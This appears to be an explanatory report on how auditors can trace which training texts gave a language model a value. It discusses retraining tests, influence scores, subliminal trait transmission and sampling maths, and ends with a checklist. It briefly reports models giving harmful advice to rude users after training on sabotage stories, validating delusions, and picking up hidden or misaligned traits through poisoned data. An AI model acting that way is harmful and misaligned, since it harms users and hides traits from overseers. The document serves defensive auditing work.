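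Removing a single story is almost useless as a test of whether it taught the model a value. In *Story Imprinting*, the 100 sabotage stories raised GPT-4.1's rate of harmful advice to rude users by about 15 percentage points, to 16%. If each story contributed equally, one would account for 0.15 percentage points. The researchers held 720 conversations with rude users per model, which gives the 16% figure a standard error of about 1.4 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one story, they would have needed more than 900,000 conversations with each of two models, and random differences between training runs could still have hidden it. If 99 stories teach the trait nearly as well as 100, removing one would have an even smaller effect.

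Removing all 100 at once would work only if the auditor already knows which stories belong together. An auditor who removes every fable about an honest miller might leave thousands about honest bakers. Sindlinger and colleagues had the same problem with facts. They removed every sentence they found that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. The share of facts their Wikipedia model knew fell by just 3.2 percentage points from 20.5%, because the model could still get most of those facts right from the remaining text.

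Retraining without the suspected texts is still the most direct test of whether they caused a value, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing what the texts have in common. The auditor should also remove a random group of the same size, to see how much the model changes anyway, and repeat both runs several times. The auditor can also train a fresh copy on the suspected texts to see whether the value appears. These tests are affordable for fine-tuning data, but for pretraining data they would mean building the model again, so an auditor would probably have to use a smaller model and hope that it learns the value from the same texts.

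### Asking the model

Asking the model is easy, but its answer is a poor guide to its sources. The experiments on self-reports suggest that a model may describe an odd habit correctly without being able to name the texts behind it. An auditor learns nothing about the miller if the model answers with a story about a baker and a ring that isn't in the training data.

A model's false answers can still contain clues to the stories it was trained on. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* mentions a case in which Anthropic found that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. An auditor should therefore keep any unusual names and details from the model's answers and search for them, though if the model no longer retains specific episodes from the stories, its answers won't contain any.

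### Predicting a value before training

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also makes a more basic objection to tracing values. If researchers score every training text by its influence on some behavior, one text will always rank first and another last. In the post's example, the model OLMo 3 began to validate users' delusions after training on pairs of better and worse answers. As one might expect, the top-ranked pair favored going along with a request, while the bottom-ranked pair favored refusing. Researchers couldn't tell from the scores why the first kind of example had outweighed the second.

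The researchers tried to predict how a model's values would change using only the training data and the model before training. They measured the values with about 44,000 questions, each a choice between two of 265 values. Predictions based on the model's internal states usually correlated with the actual changes, but the researchers call the results "somewhat inconclusive". Many values rose or fell together depending on how readily a model refused requests, so a method that predicted only refusals would have looked fairly good at predicting values.

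A comparison of prediction methods is relevant to the search for gist. One model became less safe after training on buggy answers to programming requests. Text embeddings couldn't predict this change because the requests looked harmless, but the model's internal states predicted it moderately well.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, ran a more controlled test. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained separate copies of four base models on one value at a time, and measured how each copy's other values changed. If a copy followed a second value in a share *a* of test cases before training and a larger share *a′* afterwards, its score was

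(a′ − a) / (1 − a)

For example, a model that went from 40% to 70% would score 0.5, because it had closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers then tried to predict these scores from two measures of how similar the values were. The similarity of their written descriptions barely predicted the scores, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The similarity of the model's internal states when it acted on each value did much better, at 0.45, though the highest possible correlation was about 0.89.

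An auditor who searches only for texts about honesty could therefore miss texts about another value that made the model more honest as a side effect. But Liu and colleagues trained each copy on example answers and knew which value it was learning. Predicting what a model will learn from fables is harder, because someone first has to work out what the fables teach.

### Traits with no visible trace

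A model can also pick up a trait from text that has nothing to do with it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on these numbers also came to prefer owls. The same method passed on broad misalignment. The researchers call this transmission subliminal learning.

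The effect isn't limited to numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested paraphrases written by a model with a favorite animal. When that animal was the dolphin, training a student model on paraphrases of unrelated text raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and training on paraphrases of text that contradicted the preference raised it by 18.1 points. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new tasks it tried, including summarizing news stories, and presented a method for detecting and preventing it.

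Language models wrote the stories in most experiments on story training, so the stories could pass on traits of the models that wrote them. For example, a dishonest model might write a fable about an honest miller that makes models trained on it slightly less honest. An auditor who checked the moral of every fable would not detect this effect.

The danger may be limited. The evidence comes mostly from teachers and students based on the same model. The traits were mostly simple, such as favorite animals and trees, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation, according to Nature Asia's summary. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in the open models they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights and appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The effect also depended on the standing instructions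 at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the instructions from its training, but in only 13% without them. GPT-4.1 also showed the effect, but Nief's team couldn't examine how OpenAI fine-tunes it.

A trait that depends on the instructions is less likely to show up in ordinary use, but easier for an auditor to miss. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that audits after training can detect and remove traits tied to a single word, such as a favorite animal, but can detect only the symptom of broader behavior. Honesty would presumably count as broader behavior. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each text and testing that model for unwanted traits, so that no one has to find the signal in the text.

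### How many stories to read

An auditor may also want to read some of the training data. Take the 6,000 stories in *Story Imprinting*, of which 100 show sabotage. The chance that a random sample of 50 contains none of the 100 is

(5,900 / 6,000) × (5,899 / 5,999) × … × (5,851 / 5,951) ≈ 0.43

An auditor who reads 50 stories has a 43% chance of seeing nothing unusual. The auditor has to read 176 stories to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is unusual.

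That assumes the auditor recognizes a sabotage story every time. Subtly harmful advice about planning a trip is easy to overlook, and a reader who noticed it half the time would need to read about 350 stories. If the same 100 stories were among six million texts, even a reader who never missed one would need to read about 177,000. Having a language model read everything avoids the sampling problem, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts, the 100 real cases would be mixed in with about 60,000 false alarms.

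*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found that 1% of a dataset gave much the same predictions as the whole. Such a small sample probably works only when a value is spread throughout the data. A 1% sample of the 6,000 stories would contain 60 and would miss the sabotage completely 36% of the time.

### An order for the checks

It makes sense to begin by testing the model at each saved stage of training. If the value first appears after fine-tuning, the auditor can start by searching thousands of texts instead of trillions of words, though earlier training may have made the model more likely to learn the value. The checks that need little compute come next, because they can suggest which texts to group together for the checks that need more. Even a clear result at any of these steps doesn't rule out other explanations.

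| Check, in order | Clean result | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Test each saved stage of training** | The value doesn't change at a stage | That its texts had no effect. The change may need a trigger, such as an insult, or other texts may have canceled it out. |
| **2. Identify and test the models that wrote the texts** | None shows the trait | That the texts are safe. A test with different instructions can miss a trait, and a story can portray one that its author lacks. |
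| **3. Ask the model, and search for any details it gives** | It names no real story | That no story taught the value. The model may have kept only the lesson. |
| **4. Search for words that name the trait** | No matches | That no text conveys it in other words or through body language. |
| **5. Read a random sample** | Nothing unusual in 176 texts | That the trait is absent. It may be rarer than one text in 60, or hard to notice. |
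| **6. Search all the texts by meaning** | No text has the expected moral | That the texts didn't teach it. It may have come from texts about another value, or from a subliminal signal. |
| **7. Calculate influence scores for the trait** | No text stands out | That the value came from somewhere else. Thousands of texts may each have contributed a little. |
| **8. Retrain without the suspected group, and without a random group of the same size** | The value remains in both cases | That the suspected group didn't teach it. The remaining texts may have been enough on their own. |
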